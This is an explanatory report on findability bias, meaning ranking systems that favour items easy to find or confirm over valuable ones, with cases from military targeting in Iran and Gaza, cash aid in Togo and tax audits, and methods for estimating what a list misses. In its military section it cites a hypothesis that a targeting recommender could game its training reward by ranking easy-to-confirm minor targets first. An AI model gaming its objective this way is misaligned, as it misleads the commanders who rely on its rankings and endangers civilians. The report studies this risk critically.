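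There are still practical reasons to rank by risk. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (2024) found that it tends to do better than choosing people at random, and that real datasets can be too small to show reliably who benefits. When the researchers simulated more accurate estimates of benefit, ranking by benefit consistently did better than ranking by risk, unless policymakers had an extremely strong preference for helping high-risk people whether or not the treatment worked for them.

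## Military and social targeting

Armies and aid agencies choose from much larger populations than a hospital, which has at least some record of everyone on its wards. Their software can list only the people and objects that leave data behind, such as a radar signal, a vehicle in a satellite image or a history of phone calls. As a result, a target list may omit an enemy commander who sends messages by courier, and an aid list may omit a farmer without a phone.

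### What military decision-support systems do

A military decision-support system gives information to the people who decide whether to attack, whereas an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without human intervention. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, write that decision-support systems can describe a situation, predict what might happen or recommend an action. Armies can use them at several stages, including when drawing up target lists and assessing the results of an attack. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, list satellite images, communications, audio signals and biometric data among the inputs.

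The best-known example is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which the US military used in its 2026 campaign against Iran. Maven combines data from radar, satellites, drones and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Commanders can ask it for a list of a certain type of target, such as missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, Maven can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

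Military AI systems can fail in different ways depending on what they do. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) warns that a criticism of one system may not apply to another, and it treats software that processes intelligence separately from software that recommends targets. A program that only recognizes vehicles in images can miss a hidden one, while a program that recommends targets can also rank a minor target above an important one.

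### The hypothesis about easy targets

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a 2026 memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that such a program might learn to put "easy-to-confirm lower-value targets" ahead of high-value ones. This could happen if the people who fine-tune it accidentally reward a slightly wrong objective. They give it as an example of specification gaming.

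This is a hypothesis, and the memo describes no case of a military system doing this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways say the general kinds of failure they list have appeared in experiments with frontier models and could plausibly affect military systems.

Analysts may be able to confirm within hours that a recommended target was a supply truck, but may need months to learn whether destroying it helped to end the war, if they ever do. Rewarding a recommender for each confirmed target would therefore favor trucks over command posts that are harder to confirm, just as counting confirmed frauds favors small ones. A developer could give more points for command posts, but would then need a defensible estimate of how much each kind of target matters.

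### Evidence from Iran

Testing the hypothesis would require a system's rankings and a record of what it left out. Militaries publish neither, so the public evidence is indirect.

Some of the bias comes from the data. *AI for Military Decision Making*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), warns that the availability of sensors, enemy deception and the use of social media can skew what a system learns about a battlefield. If drones watch one valley and not the next, the software will find more targets in the first regardless of where the enemy is, even if its training objective is perfect.

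The campaign against Iran began on February 28, 2026. The *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) from CENTCOM, the US command in charge, reports more than 11,000 targets struck by March 28. Klare cites a White House figure of more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. These included 1,500 air defense targets, 1,450 industrial sites, and over 2,000 command and control targets.

A high number of strikes doesn't show that AI found the targets, or that the targets were minor. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours came from a list the military had kept for years. The pace later settled at 300 to 500 a day, partly because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. CSIS adds that the military had probably used up the original list,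 and that new targets take time to identify and validate.

The weapons that survived are more suggestive. The Stimson Center, a think tank critical of the war, cites press reports of classified US assessments that Iran kept about 70% of its missiles and mobile launchers. In April, FDD's Long War Journal (2026) gave lower estimates of a third to over half for the missiles and 20% to 50% for the launchers. The Stimson Center also reports that US attacks destroyed 161 naval vessels but left Iran able to threaten shipping with fast boats and land-based missiles, which had already been the main danger to ships.

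Findability bias would produce this pattern, because large ships are easier to find than mobile launchers. An unbiased campaign might produce it too, because weapons in tunnels are hard to destroy even when the attacker knows where they are, and sinking the navy was one of the campaign's stated aims. Evidence of bias would have to show that moving effort from the easy targets to the hard ones would have achieved more. None of these accounts connects the surviving weapons to the way AI ranked targets.

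How officials described success is a separate concern. CENTCOM's fact sheet counts targets, damaged vessels and combat flights, but these counts don't measure what the strikes achieved. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) argues that a war should be judged by its political objectives, not the number of targets destroyed. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the former US official Steven Feldstein says that militaries mainly use these systems to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If a system were trained to increase counts like CENTCOM's, it would favor easy targets.

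Old records can also make the wrong target easy to list. On the first day of the war, US missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Klare reports a preliminary finding that US intelligence maps didn't show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. Officials said in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause. But a later account, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), summarizes a Bloomberg investigation in which officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed outdated intelligence, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The error was misidentifying a building, not choosing a minor military target over a major one. Findability may still matter here, because a fixed building in an old database is easy to retrieve,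 and checking whether the entry is still correct takes time.

### Reporting from Gaza

The clearest allegation that an army chose whom to attack, and where, based on how easily people could be found comes from Gaza. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to mark people as suspected militants. His sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said the army often attacked them at home, usually at night with their families present, because they were easier to locate there than during military activity. Another system, called Where's Daddy?, reportedly signaled when they had gone home.

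The Israeli military denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was a militant. It also rejected the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

If the reporting is accurate, officers chose the easy place to attack, and no model had to learn the preference. The case would therefore show findability bias in a military organization, but not the fault that Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe. It would also differ from the tax examples because attacking someone at home endangers the rest of the household, whereas a small fraud is worth the same however an inspector finds it.

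### Commanders' priorities and faster processing

Military officials reply that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign against Iran, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. DefenseScoop notes that Cooper didn't say which AI systems the command was using. Commanders also decide what the software should look for. If they asked Maven for missile batteries and got a list full of supply trucks, they would easily see that it had failed.

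Speed could even reduce findability bias. A later report from CSET describes a demonstration in which 20 soldiers using Maven did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. If mobile launchers are hard to find mainly because analysts can't get through the images before the launchers move, faster processing will help most with these targets. Iran provides some evidence for this. According to LatestLY's *US Iran War Over 13000 Targets Struck in Operation Epic Fury*, General Dan Caine said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 targets emerged in real time during the fighting. A slower process would probably have missed many of them, though Caine's figure doesn't show how important they were.

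Both replies have limits. An officer who reviews a list can reject a target but can't easily notice one that is missing, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the software has shaped the decision before it reaches the officer. Faster processing can't find what no sensor recorded. A commander can partly correct for this by sending drones to places with poor coverage, but only if someone knows where the gaps are.

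Faster targeting is not necessarily more careful. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early US experiments with military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that the AI reduced harm.

### Proportionality and the value of a target

The law of war also requires attackers to weigh a target's military value. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The United States and Israel have not joined the protocol, but both accept this rule, known as *proportionality*, as customary law.

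Even when planners are certain what a target is, they must still judge whether attacking it is proportionate. Suppose they expect a strike to kill five civilians. The law might allow the strike if it would destroy a headquarters directing a major offensive, but forbid it if it would destroy a nearly empty storehouse, although both are military targets. Software that overstated the value of targets that are easy to find could therefore lead a commander to approve an unlawful attack.

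Proportionality also changes how the ranking rule applies. An office that ranks returns by expected value per dollar can offset a high cost on one return with a large enough gain on another. The law of war doesn't allow this, because each attack has to be proportionate by itself, however successful the overall campaign is.

When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the protocol also requires an attacker to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. A commander can't make that choice properly if the target safest for civilians was harder to detect and never reached the list.

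Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, used the reported Israeli systems as a case study. They argue that such systems increasingly help identify and nominate targets, and that this can restrict human involvement in legally important decisions. *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025), from the International Committee of the Red Cross, warns of unintended harm when training data over-represent or under-represent people of certain ages, dialects, genders or skin colors.

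### Phone data and cash aid in Togo

People who are hard to find are often the ones an aid program most wants to reach. In April 2020 the government of Togo, a West African country of about 8 million people, launched Novissi, a program to send cash to people who had lost work during the pandemic. The government had no register of household incomes, and its last census was from 2011. It first paid informal workers around the capital, then wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest of the country's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas.

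*Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* describes how Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) helped the government do this. They used wealth estimates from satellite images to identify the poorest cantons. They then surveyed thousands of phone subscribers about their living standards and trained a model to predict those standards from records of phone use. The program paid the subscribers with the lowest predicted living standards. It had enough money for 29% of the people in these areas, so they measured how many of the poorest 29% each targeting method would miss. They also simulated a national program.

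| Method of choosing recipients | Poorest missed, rural program | Poorest missed, national simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone data and machine learning | 53% | 50% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Everyone in the poorest prefectures (larger areas) | 61% | 55% |
| Everyone in the poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| The poorest occupation, farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| Informal workers, the program's first rule | 78% | 76% |
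| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
| Proxy means test | – | 37% |

A *proxy means test* estimates a household's living standard from facts such as its possessions. It did best in the national simulation, but Togo didn't have the data to use it. It would also probably do worse in practice, because Aiken and colleagues built and evaluated it on the same households. Among the methods available for the rural program, the phone model missed the fewest poor people. Although it favored people who were easy to find, using it was reasonable in an emergency because hungry people couldn't wait for a register to be built.

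The figures for the rural program have two weaknesses. The phone survey didn't measure what people consumed, so the researchers used a proxy means test to estimate who was poorest, and that test captures only about 48% of the variation in consumption. The comparison also covers only phone subscribers, so the 53% counted as missed doesn't include poor people without phones.

In a national survey from 2018 and 2019, only 65% of people owned a phone. In rural areas, 71% of men did but only 33% of women. These figures somewhat overstate how many people were excluded, since several people could register through one phone if each had a SIM card, and ownership had probably risen by 2020. Still, the program paid people through their phones, so a better model couldn't have helped anyone without access to a phone.

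Other requirements also excluded people. Recipients had to be registered to vote, and about 87% of adults were. The model could score only people who had made a call or sent a text in the previous months, and 27% of the SIM cards used to register had no such record, probably because many were new or rarely used. Only about 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after an average of four attempts. The same people often failed several requirements, so multiplying these percentages would exaggerate how many people were excluded.

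Aiken and colleagues also checked the model for unfairness and found that it was not systematically more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. But the check compared households by the sex of their head and covered only 4,171 households with an active phone number, out of 6,171 surveyed. It therefore couldn't detect the exclusion of women who had no phone. A program can reach far fewer rural women than men even if its model treats everyone in its data fairly.

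The phone records also had to be recent. When the model and records were about 18 months old, the share of payments going to the poorest people fell by 10% to 14%, which would have removed most of the advantage over choosing whole areas.

### The poorest and those who gain most

These comparisons assume that the goal is to reach the poorest people. An aid program might instead try to choose the people a payment would help most, as a clinic can rank patients by benefit instead of risk.

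Aiken and colleagues estimated the total benefit of each method with a standard formula from economics. For a person who consumes *y* and receives a payment *b*, it gives a welfare of

(*y* + *b*)^(1 − ρ) / (1 − ρ)

where ρ controls how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. With ρ = 3, as in the study, the value of a small extra payment is proportional to 1/*y*³. A dollar therefore does eight times as much good for someone living on $1 a day as for someone living on $2. Under this formula, the poorest people always gain most from a payment of a given size, so the two goals can't conflict.

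One person may have lived on $1 a day for years, while another has just fallen from $4 to $1.50 and will lose their shop unless they get help this month. Ranking by poverty favors the first, but a payment might do more lasting good for the second. Aiken and colleagues note that the people hit hardest by a natural disaster may not be the poorest, and suggest training a model to find those whose consumption has fallen most. Such a model would still depend on phone records, and a sudden change in phone use might make the shopkeeper easier to find than the person who has been poor for years.

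Who should come first depends on what the program is for. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) point out in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* that public agencies often want to help the people in greatest need, even if helping others would raise average outcomes more. A list meant to follow this priority has findability bias if it passes over the people in greatest need because they are hard to find, but not merely because it gives up some total benefit.

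### Better prediction or more capacity

An agency that misses half of the people it wants to reach can improve its model or pay to check more people. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues compare these options. Let α be the share of the population the agency can check, and β the share that counts as worst-off. The agency checks the people with the worst predictions, and the value of the system is the share of the worst-off it reaches. The *prediction-access ratio* is

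gain from checking more people / gain from better prediction

The agency should expand its capacity if the cost of doing so, divided by the cost of improving the model, is less than this ratio.

Their mathematical model assumes that both outcomes and prediction errors follow a bell curve. R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain, then fully describes how good the predictions are. The table applies their formula to an agency that wants to reach the worst-off 20%.

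| Share checked | R² | Worst-off people reached |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 44% |
| 20% | 0.45 | 54% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 69% |

Checking another 20% of the population raises the share reached by about 25 percentage points, while the better model raises it by about 11. The extra checks are therefore the better investment unless they cost more than about 2.4 times as much as improving the model.

Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues prove that small increases in capacity usually help more than equal increases in R² when predictions are of moderate quality and the agency can't check more people than it wants to reach. Better prediction helps most when a model is hardly better than chance, because a small improvement then makes a large difference, or when it is nearly perfect, because a further improvement can remove the last mistakes.

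They tested the theory on German records covering about 554,000 periods of unemployment. Their model predicted how long each new jobseeker would stay out of work and had an R² of 0.15, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15% of cases lasted more than a year. By checking 10% of jobseekers, an employment office would reach 28% of these long-term cases, and by checking 25% it would reach 56%. To reach three-quarters, it would have to check about 40%. A much simpler model that fits on one sheet of paper reached 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk, so an office could make up the difference by checking some more jobseekers.

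More capacity helps reach people who look less needy in the data than they are, but not people who are missing from it. With a larger budget, the agency in Togo would have reached more poor subscribers but nobody without access to a phone. To reach people without that access, it would have needed another way to register and pay them, such as visits to villages.

The result also depends on Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues' assumption that checking someone who turns out not to need help does no harm. This is roughly true of an interview at an employment office, less true of a tax audit, and false of an air strike.

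## How to measure what a list leaves out

A tax office learns nothing about the returns it doesn't check, so the easiest score to calculate is the hit rate, which uses only the checked returns. Detecting findability bias also requires an estimate of what the list left out.

### Hit rate and value-weighted recall

*Recall* is the share of all the real items that a system finds. *Value-weighted recall* counts each item by its value:

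value-weighted recall = value of the items confirmed / value of all the real items

The tax office in the earlier example has ninety possible frauds worth $1,000 each and ten worth $20,000 each. Suppose all 100 are real, worth $290,000 in total, but some checks fail to prove them. On average, ten checks of small frauds prove nine, and ten checks of large ones prove two.

| Ten checks | Hit rate | Recall | Value-weighted recall |
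|---|---|---|---|
| Small frauds | 90% | 9% | 3.1% |
| Large frauds | 20% | 2% | 13.8% |

The list of small frauds does better on both scores based on the number of cases, but much worse on the one based on money. Both value-weighted figures are low because the office can make only ten checks. Even an oracle that knew in advance which checks would succeed would recover $48,000 on average, or 16.6% of the total. The list of large frauds recovers 83% of that amount, and the list of small ones recovers 19%.

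The total depends on what the unproven cases are. If they were honest returns, the frauds would be worth only $121,000 on average, and the two scores would be 7.4% and 33.1%. The second would still be about 4.4 times the first, because both scores are divided by the same total. An office can therefore tell which of two lists recovers more without knowing what both missed. It needs the total only to work out how much is left.

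### The findability gap

Value-weighted recall can be low for many reasons, such as a small budget or poor predictions. To test whether ease of finding is the reason, one has to compare items that differ in ease but not in value. There is no standard score for this, but one is simple to construct. Call it the *findability gap*:

findability gap = share of easy items listed − share of hard items listed

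where all the items are real and have about the same value. The last condition matters, as an invented example with 1,400 frauds shows.

| | Easy frauds listed | Hard frauds listed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth $1,000 | 90 of 900 (10%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 10 points |
| Worth $20,000 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 72 of 300 (24%) | 66 points |
| All | 180 of 1,000 (18%) | 72 of 400 (18%) | 0 points |

Among frauds of the same size, this software is much more likely to list the easy ones than the hard ones. The overall rates hide this because most of the hard frauds are large and the software lists large frauds more often, so it appears to list easy and hard frauds equally.

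Research on algorithmic fairness uses a similar measure, the difference between groups in the *true-positive rate* (the share of real cases that a system flags). One constraint Black tested equalized this rate across income groups. The findability gap treats easy-to-find and hard-to-find items as the groups. It compares only items of equal value, because otherwise a system could close the gap by adding the hard-to-find items that matter least.

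Items must be classed as hard or easy without using the list itself, because otherwise any item the system missed would count as hard. Better evidence would be the hours inspectors spent on similar cases, or whether a bank had reported the income independently. A gap can also come from the ranking rule rather than from bias. If hard frauds take five times as long to check, the ranking rule will leave many of them off too. The bias is therefore the gap in the system's list minus the gap in the list the ranking rule would produce.

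An audit of restaurant recommendations comes close to measuring such a gap. Pitenin (2026), in *Invisible to the Machine*, counted 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in two areas of Bali and collected 2,208 answers from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity. At least 85.6% of the venues never appeared. That isn't a fault by itself, since no tourist needs thousands of suggestions, but which venues did appear is more telling. After adjusting for other features, venues with their own website had 1.92 times the odds of being recommended, and those with listed prices had 1.54 times the odds. A higher star rating made no significant difference to whether a venue was recommended, though it helped a venue rank higher among those an assistant had already chosen.

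Star ratings are a rough measure of value, and the number of reviews, which also predicted a recommendation, may partly reflect quality. The count covered only places on Google Maps, so it left out any café too obscure to be listed there. Norly, which funded and conducted the study, has a commercial interest in the subject.

In document search, Wilkie and Azzopardi (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias*, asked whether good systems make relevant documents more retrievable than irrelevant ones. They tested three ranking formulas, each with a range of settings, on three test collections. For every setting, they calculated documents' retrievability from roughly 450,000 to 620,000 two-word queries, then divided the average for documents that human judges had marked relevant to a topic by the average for those marked irrelevant. A ratio above 1 means that the relevant documents are easier to retrieve on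 average across all these queries, not just those about the topic. In seven of the nine combinations of collection and formula, settings with a higher ratio also produced significantly better search results.

This is a weaker test than the findability gap, because the ratio could be high even if an engine constantly returned half of the relevant documents and never returned the other half. Wilkie and Azzopardi found that among the documents an engine failed to return for a topic, the relevant ones tended to be less retrievable than the irrelevant ones, at least in the collection they plotted. They had to exclude documents that nobody had judged. Judges normally see only what earlier search engines returned, so a relevant document that all of those engines missed isn't counted.

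### Random audits

The most direct way to estimate misses is to check a random sample of everything, whether or not the system listed it. Estimating a share to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes at most 385 observations. But recall is the share of real cases that the system listed, so the sample needs to include about 385 fraudulent returns. If 2% of returns are fraudulent, the office has to check about 19,250 returns.

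Value is harder to estimate because a few cases can hold most of it. If one return in 10,000 contains a very large fraud, a random sample of 1,000 has less than a 10% chance of including one. Agencies therefore sample some groups more heavily and adjust the results afterward. The IRS's random audits for 2006 to 2013 covered 105,167 taxpayers, including 12,003 in the top 1% by reported income.

A larger sample doesn't help if the check itself fails. In *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025) show that this happened in the IRS's random audits. Auditors found that people at most income levels had failed to report about 4% to 5% of their income, whether deliberately or by mistake, but they found only 0.6% unreported among the top 0.01%. Guyton and colleagues argue that the richest taxpayers were better at hiding income, not more honest.

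The simplest evidence comes from the IRS's ordinary audits, which covered about 17% of the top 0.01% of taxpayers each year. Examiners proposed an average of $967 million a year in additional tax. Even if everyone else in the group had paid in full, that would be 1.2% of what the group owed. The random audits put the unpaid share for the whole group below 0.05%. The random sample includes few taxpayers from this group, so chance could explain the gap if the unaudited taxpayers owed nothing more. But if the ordinary audits found only half of the group's unpaid tax, the gap is too large for chance to explain.

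One reason is that examiners often didn't look where the income was. Many rich people own partnerships or S corporations, businesses whose profits are taxable on the owners' personal returns. Examiners in the random program rarely checked the business's own return, and found that owners had under-reported about 5% of this income. For sole proprietors, whose accounts they did examine, the figure was 37%. A separate program that randomly audited 4,515 S corporations found that they had left out 19.5% of their net income.

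### Sampling the discarded pile

Checking a random sample of only the rejected items takes less work than sampling everything, because the office has already checked the items on its list. Lawyers do this when they must hand over the relevant documents from a collection too large to read. Software sorts the documents, and reviewers read a random sample of those it rejected.

Lawyers can greatly overestimate how much they have found. In a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, experienced lawyers believed that their keyword searches had found at least 75% of the relevant documents, when they had found about 20%.

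Suppose software selects 20,000 documents out of a million, and 16,000 of these are relevant. Reviewers read 1,500 of the 980,000 rejected documents and find six relevant ones, or 0.4%. That implies about 3,920 missed documents, so estimated recall is

16,000 / (16,000 + 3,920) = 80%

A 0.4% error rate in the discarded pile doesn't mean 99.6% recall, because the pile is so much larger than the list. The recall estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 92%, because the sample contained only six relevant documents.

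Smaller samples tend to make recall look better than it is. A sample of 100 rejected documents would contain no relevant ones about two-thirds of the time, and a naive calculation would then give perfect recall. If a random sample of *n* items contains no misses, the true rate of misses is probably below roughly 3/*n*. Finding no misses in 100 documents is therefore consistent with a rate as high as 3%, which here would mean 29,400 missed documents.

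Estimates of missed value can vary widely depending on which items are sampled. In a sample of 1,500 from 980,000 tax returns, each return stands for about 653. If the sample happens to include one $1 million fraud, the estimate of missed tax rises by about $653 million, and otherwise that fraud adds nothing. To reduce this variation, evaluators can first group the discarded items by rough value, for instance by company size, and sample most heavily from the groups where a miss would cost the most.

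Researchers who review scientific literature use the same check. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) describes a search in which a second reader reexamined 122 of 591 rejected papers and found that seven belonged in the review. The researchers restored those seven and estimated that about 21 more remained among the rejected papers, for a recall of 98.6%. They point out that this estimate covers only the papers their searches returned. They searched only in English, so they might have missed relevant papers in Chinese.

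Reviewers should not know which documents the software rejected, since they may tend to agree with it. Like random audits, the method counts a fraud as honest if the person checking it can't recognize it.

### Planted items

Another approach is to add items whose value is already known and count how many the system finds. Many airports test their baggage screeners this way. Software inserts the X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag, then records whether the screener reports it.

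Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analyzed about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Each screener had to take roughly 100 tests for the scores to reach a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. As the average score rose, the number of tests needed increased from 93 to 189, because a test that nearly everyone passes can't separate good screeners from excellent ones.

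The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items, and screeners caught 79% of the items. They caught a higher share of the planted images, some of which look artificial, so scores on the images overstate how well screeners detect real threats. But screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the images had nearly 1.5 times the odds of catching a real item. Planted items are therefore better for comparing detectors than for estimating how much each one misses.

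A tax office could measure the findability gap directly by planting fake returns. It could write 100 with missing receipts and 100 with income hidden in subsidiaries, make each fraud worth the same amount, and count how many of each kind the software lists. With 100 of each, the margin of error on the gap could be as large as 14 percentage points. Reducing it to five would take about 770 of each. Software can easily process thousands of fake returns, so sample size is less of a problem here than in tests of airport screeners.

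Writing realistic items to plant is harder. The office can imitate schemes it has discovered, but it can't plant a fraud that nobody there has thought of. A developer who knows what the planted items look like could also train the software to find them specifically.

### Later outcomes

Some missed items come to light without another check. Doctors count cancers that appear between screenings, as in the MASAI trial, and a tax office can wait for leaks, confessions or informants.

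Guyton and colleagues used a crackdown on foreign bank accounts to check what random audits had missed. After the crackdown began in 2008, thousands of Americans disclosed accounts they had hidden from the IRS. Of the people who first reported an account in a tax haven between 2009 and 2011, 187 had already been through a random audit. Examiners had noticed a reporting violation involving a foreign account in fewer than five of those audits. Many of the audits took place before examiners specifically looked for such violations, but examiners also noticed fewer than five among the 41 people audited after they started looking.

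This comparison is somewhat unfair to the auditors, because anyone they had caught would already have declared the account and so would not have been on the list of new disclosures. Guyton and colleagues therefore also looked at all the random audits together. Those audits also detected hidden accounts far less often than the disclosures implied. Nearly 7% of the top 0.01% of earners appeared on the lists of people who came forward.

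Later outcomes take time to accumulate, and estimates based on only a few are imprecise. With 100 later cases, random error alone is about 20% in either direction, and reducing it to 5% takes about 1,600 cases. The cases that come to light may also differ from those that don't. The top 0.01% of earners owned 21% of the foreign wealth that Americans disclosed, while leaked records from a Swiss bank suggest that the wealthiest 0.01% of Scandinavians owned 52% of the wealth Scandinavians hid there. The two groups aren't directly comparable, but people with the most hidden wealth may have been less willing to disclose it.

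### Capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond by marking a catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, *capture–recapture*, works with two detectors, such as two fraud models. If the first finds n₁ items, the second finds n₂, and *m* items are on both lists, the estimated total is

N = (n₁ × n₂) / m

Suppose one model finds 100 frauds and another finds 80, with 40 in common. The second model found 40% of the frauds on the first model's list. If it also found 40% of all frauds, there are 200 in total. The two models found 140 between them, so both missed about 60. Unlike random audits and sampling the discarded pile, this method doesn't require anyone to check items that neither model listed.

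The method requires strong assumptions. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands*, which applied it to two medical databases, lists four. The population must be clearly defined, researchers must be able to match cases between the databases, the databases must be independent of each other, and within each database, every case must have the same chance of appearing. Findability bias violates the last assumption because some items are harder to find than others.

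Suppose there are 100 easy frauds and 100 hard ones. Each of two models finds 90 of the easy frauds and 10 of the hard ones, and neither has any influence on the other. On average they have 81 easy frauds in common (90% of 90) and one hard one (10% of 10). The estimate is

(100 × 100) / 82 = 122

when the true number is 200. The models have found 118 different frauds, so the office would conclude that only about four remain. In fact 82 do, and 81 of them are hard. The office would believe that it had found 97% of the frauds when it had found 59%.

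The error arises because a fraud on the first list is probably easy to find, so the second model has probably found it too. *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains that two lists can become dependent in this way even when the detectors work independently. Such dependence is common in public health and usually makes estimates too low, according to *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (2017).

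If the office could tell easy frauds from hard ones, it could estimate each group separately. The formula gives 90 × 90 / 81 = 100 for the easy frauds and 10 × 10 / 1 = 100 for the hard ones, both correct. But the second estimate depends on a single shared fraud. About a third of the time, the lists would have no hard frauds in common, and the formula would have to divide by zero. If they had two in common, the estimate would fall to 50. Frauds that neither model could ever find would be missing from both estimates.

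Some researchers give a range or a minimum instead. Sun, Van Baelen and Plettinckx (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, calculate which totals are plausible given a limit on how strongly the lists depend on each other. If the office in the example assumes that the odds of the second model finding a fraud are at most five times as high when the first model found it, the range is about 122 to 138. This is still far below 200, because the odds are actually about 21 times as high. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* uses a more cautious estimator that gives only a lower bound, since mild cases of whooping cough are less likely to appear in any record.

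False matches cause the opposite error, making the estimated total too high. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, tested this on the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, in which results in one file depend on results in others. A sample of the proof's compiled files recorded 88,003 of these links. When the researchers combined this complete list with a plain text search, capture–recapture gave 1.22 times the true total. About 18% of the search's matches were false, which lengthened one list without adding to the overlap. A better search, with about 13% false matches, reduced the ratio to 1.14. For the same reason, a tax office should confirm suspected frauds before it counts them. The test couldn't show what happens when both lists miss the same hard items, because one list was already complete.

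Running one system repeatedly cannot replace a second detector. Żatuchin (2026), in *Measuring Brand and Source Discovery under Repeated LLM Queries*, put 50 shopping questions to six AI configurations 15 times each. Ten answers to a question typically contained about 90% to 95% of the brands that appeared across all 15. Further repeats would therefore add little, but the answers could still omit many suitable brands, because a brand that the model never produces would be missing from all 15.

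### What an incomplete benchmark can still show

The IRS corrects for what its random audits miss by comparing examiners. It assumes that the best examiners find everything, then estimates what the others would have found if they were as good. This correction raises the estimated share of income that people fail to report from 3.8% to 10.7%. But comparing examiners can't reveal a foreign account that none of them could have found.

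Guyton and colleagues estimated how the results of random audits change when evasion through foreign accounts, partnerships and S corporations is added. In the random audits, without the IRS's correction, the top 1% of earners account for 11.4% of unreported income. With the additions, they account for 33% in the main estimate, and for 20.7% to 44.2% under more cautious or more aggressive assumptions. The additions raise the nation's total unreported income by only 11% to 29%. The random audits were therefore a better guide to the amount of evasion than to who was responsible, which an agency needs to know when choosing whom to audit. These results apply to the audit procedures of 2006 to 2013, and better procedures might miss less.

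A benchmark with this fault can still prove that a system is missing valuable cases. If ordinary examiners find large frauds in a random sample of tax returns and the software never lists such returns, those misses are real even if the examiners overlooked other fraud. A good score proves much less. Suppose a country has $100 million of fraud that examiners can detect and $60 million that they can't. Software that finds $80 million of the detectable fraud and none of the rest would score 80%, although its true value-weighted recall is 50%.

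A comparison can also be valid if researchers know which way the benchmark errs. In Black's comparison, the random audits probably missed the most evasion among the people with the highest incomes, and the random-forest classifier selected nobody from that group. A more complete benchmark would probably have widened the lead of the model that predicts dollars, if the agency's auditors could uncover the additional evasion.

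The benchmark is least useful for judging a system that is unusually good at finding hidden cases. If software correctly flagged a return because of a secret foreign account, and the examiner found nothing, the audit would count as fruitless. The agency could estimate how often this happens by asking specialists to reexamine a random sample of the returns that examiners cleared. If they reexamined 300 and found nothing new, probably fewer than 1% of the cleared returns contain fraud that specialists can detect.

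## Training objectives that penalise findability bias

Developers can try to remove a findability bias by changing what training rewards. A tax office, for example, could start by rewarding its system for the dollars of unpaid tax it finds instead of the number of cases. More ambitious changes need information the office may not have, such as the chance that anyone would have checked a given return.

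### Rewarding value instead of confirmations

A recommender trained on confirmations earns one point for each listed item that proves real. The simplest change is to reward it for what the item was worth, minus the cost of checking:

reward = Σ (y_i × v_i − k × c_i)

The sum runs over the shortlist. For each item, y_i is 1 if the check confirms it and 0 otherwise, v_i is its value, c_i is the number of days the check takes, and *k* is the value that a day of checking would recover if spent elsewhere.

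In the office with ninety $1,000 frauds and ten $20,000 frauds, switching from the old reward to the new one shifts priority from the small frauds to the large ones, provided all checks take the same time. In Black's study of real tax data, a similar switch from predicting cases to predicting dollars more than tripled the tax detected.

The office has to know what each confirmed item was worth. An audit provides that figure, but an army may not find out for months whether destroying a target mattered.

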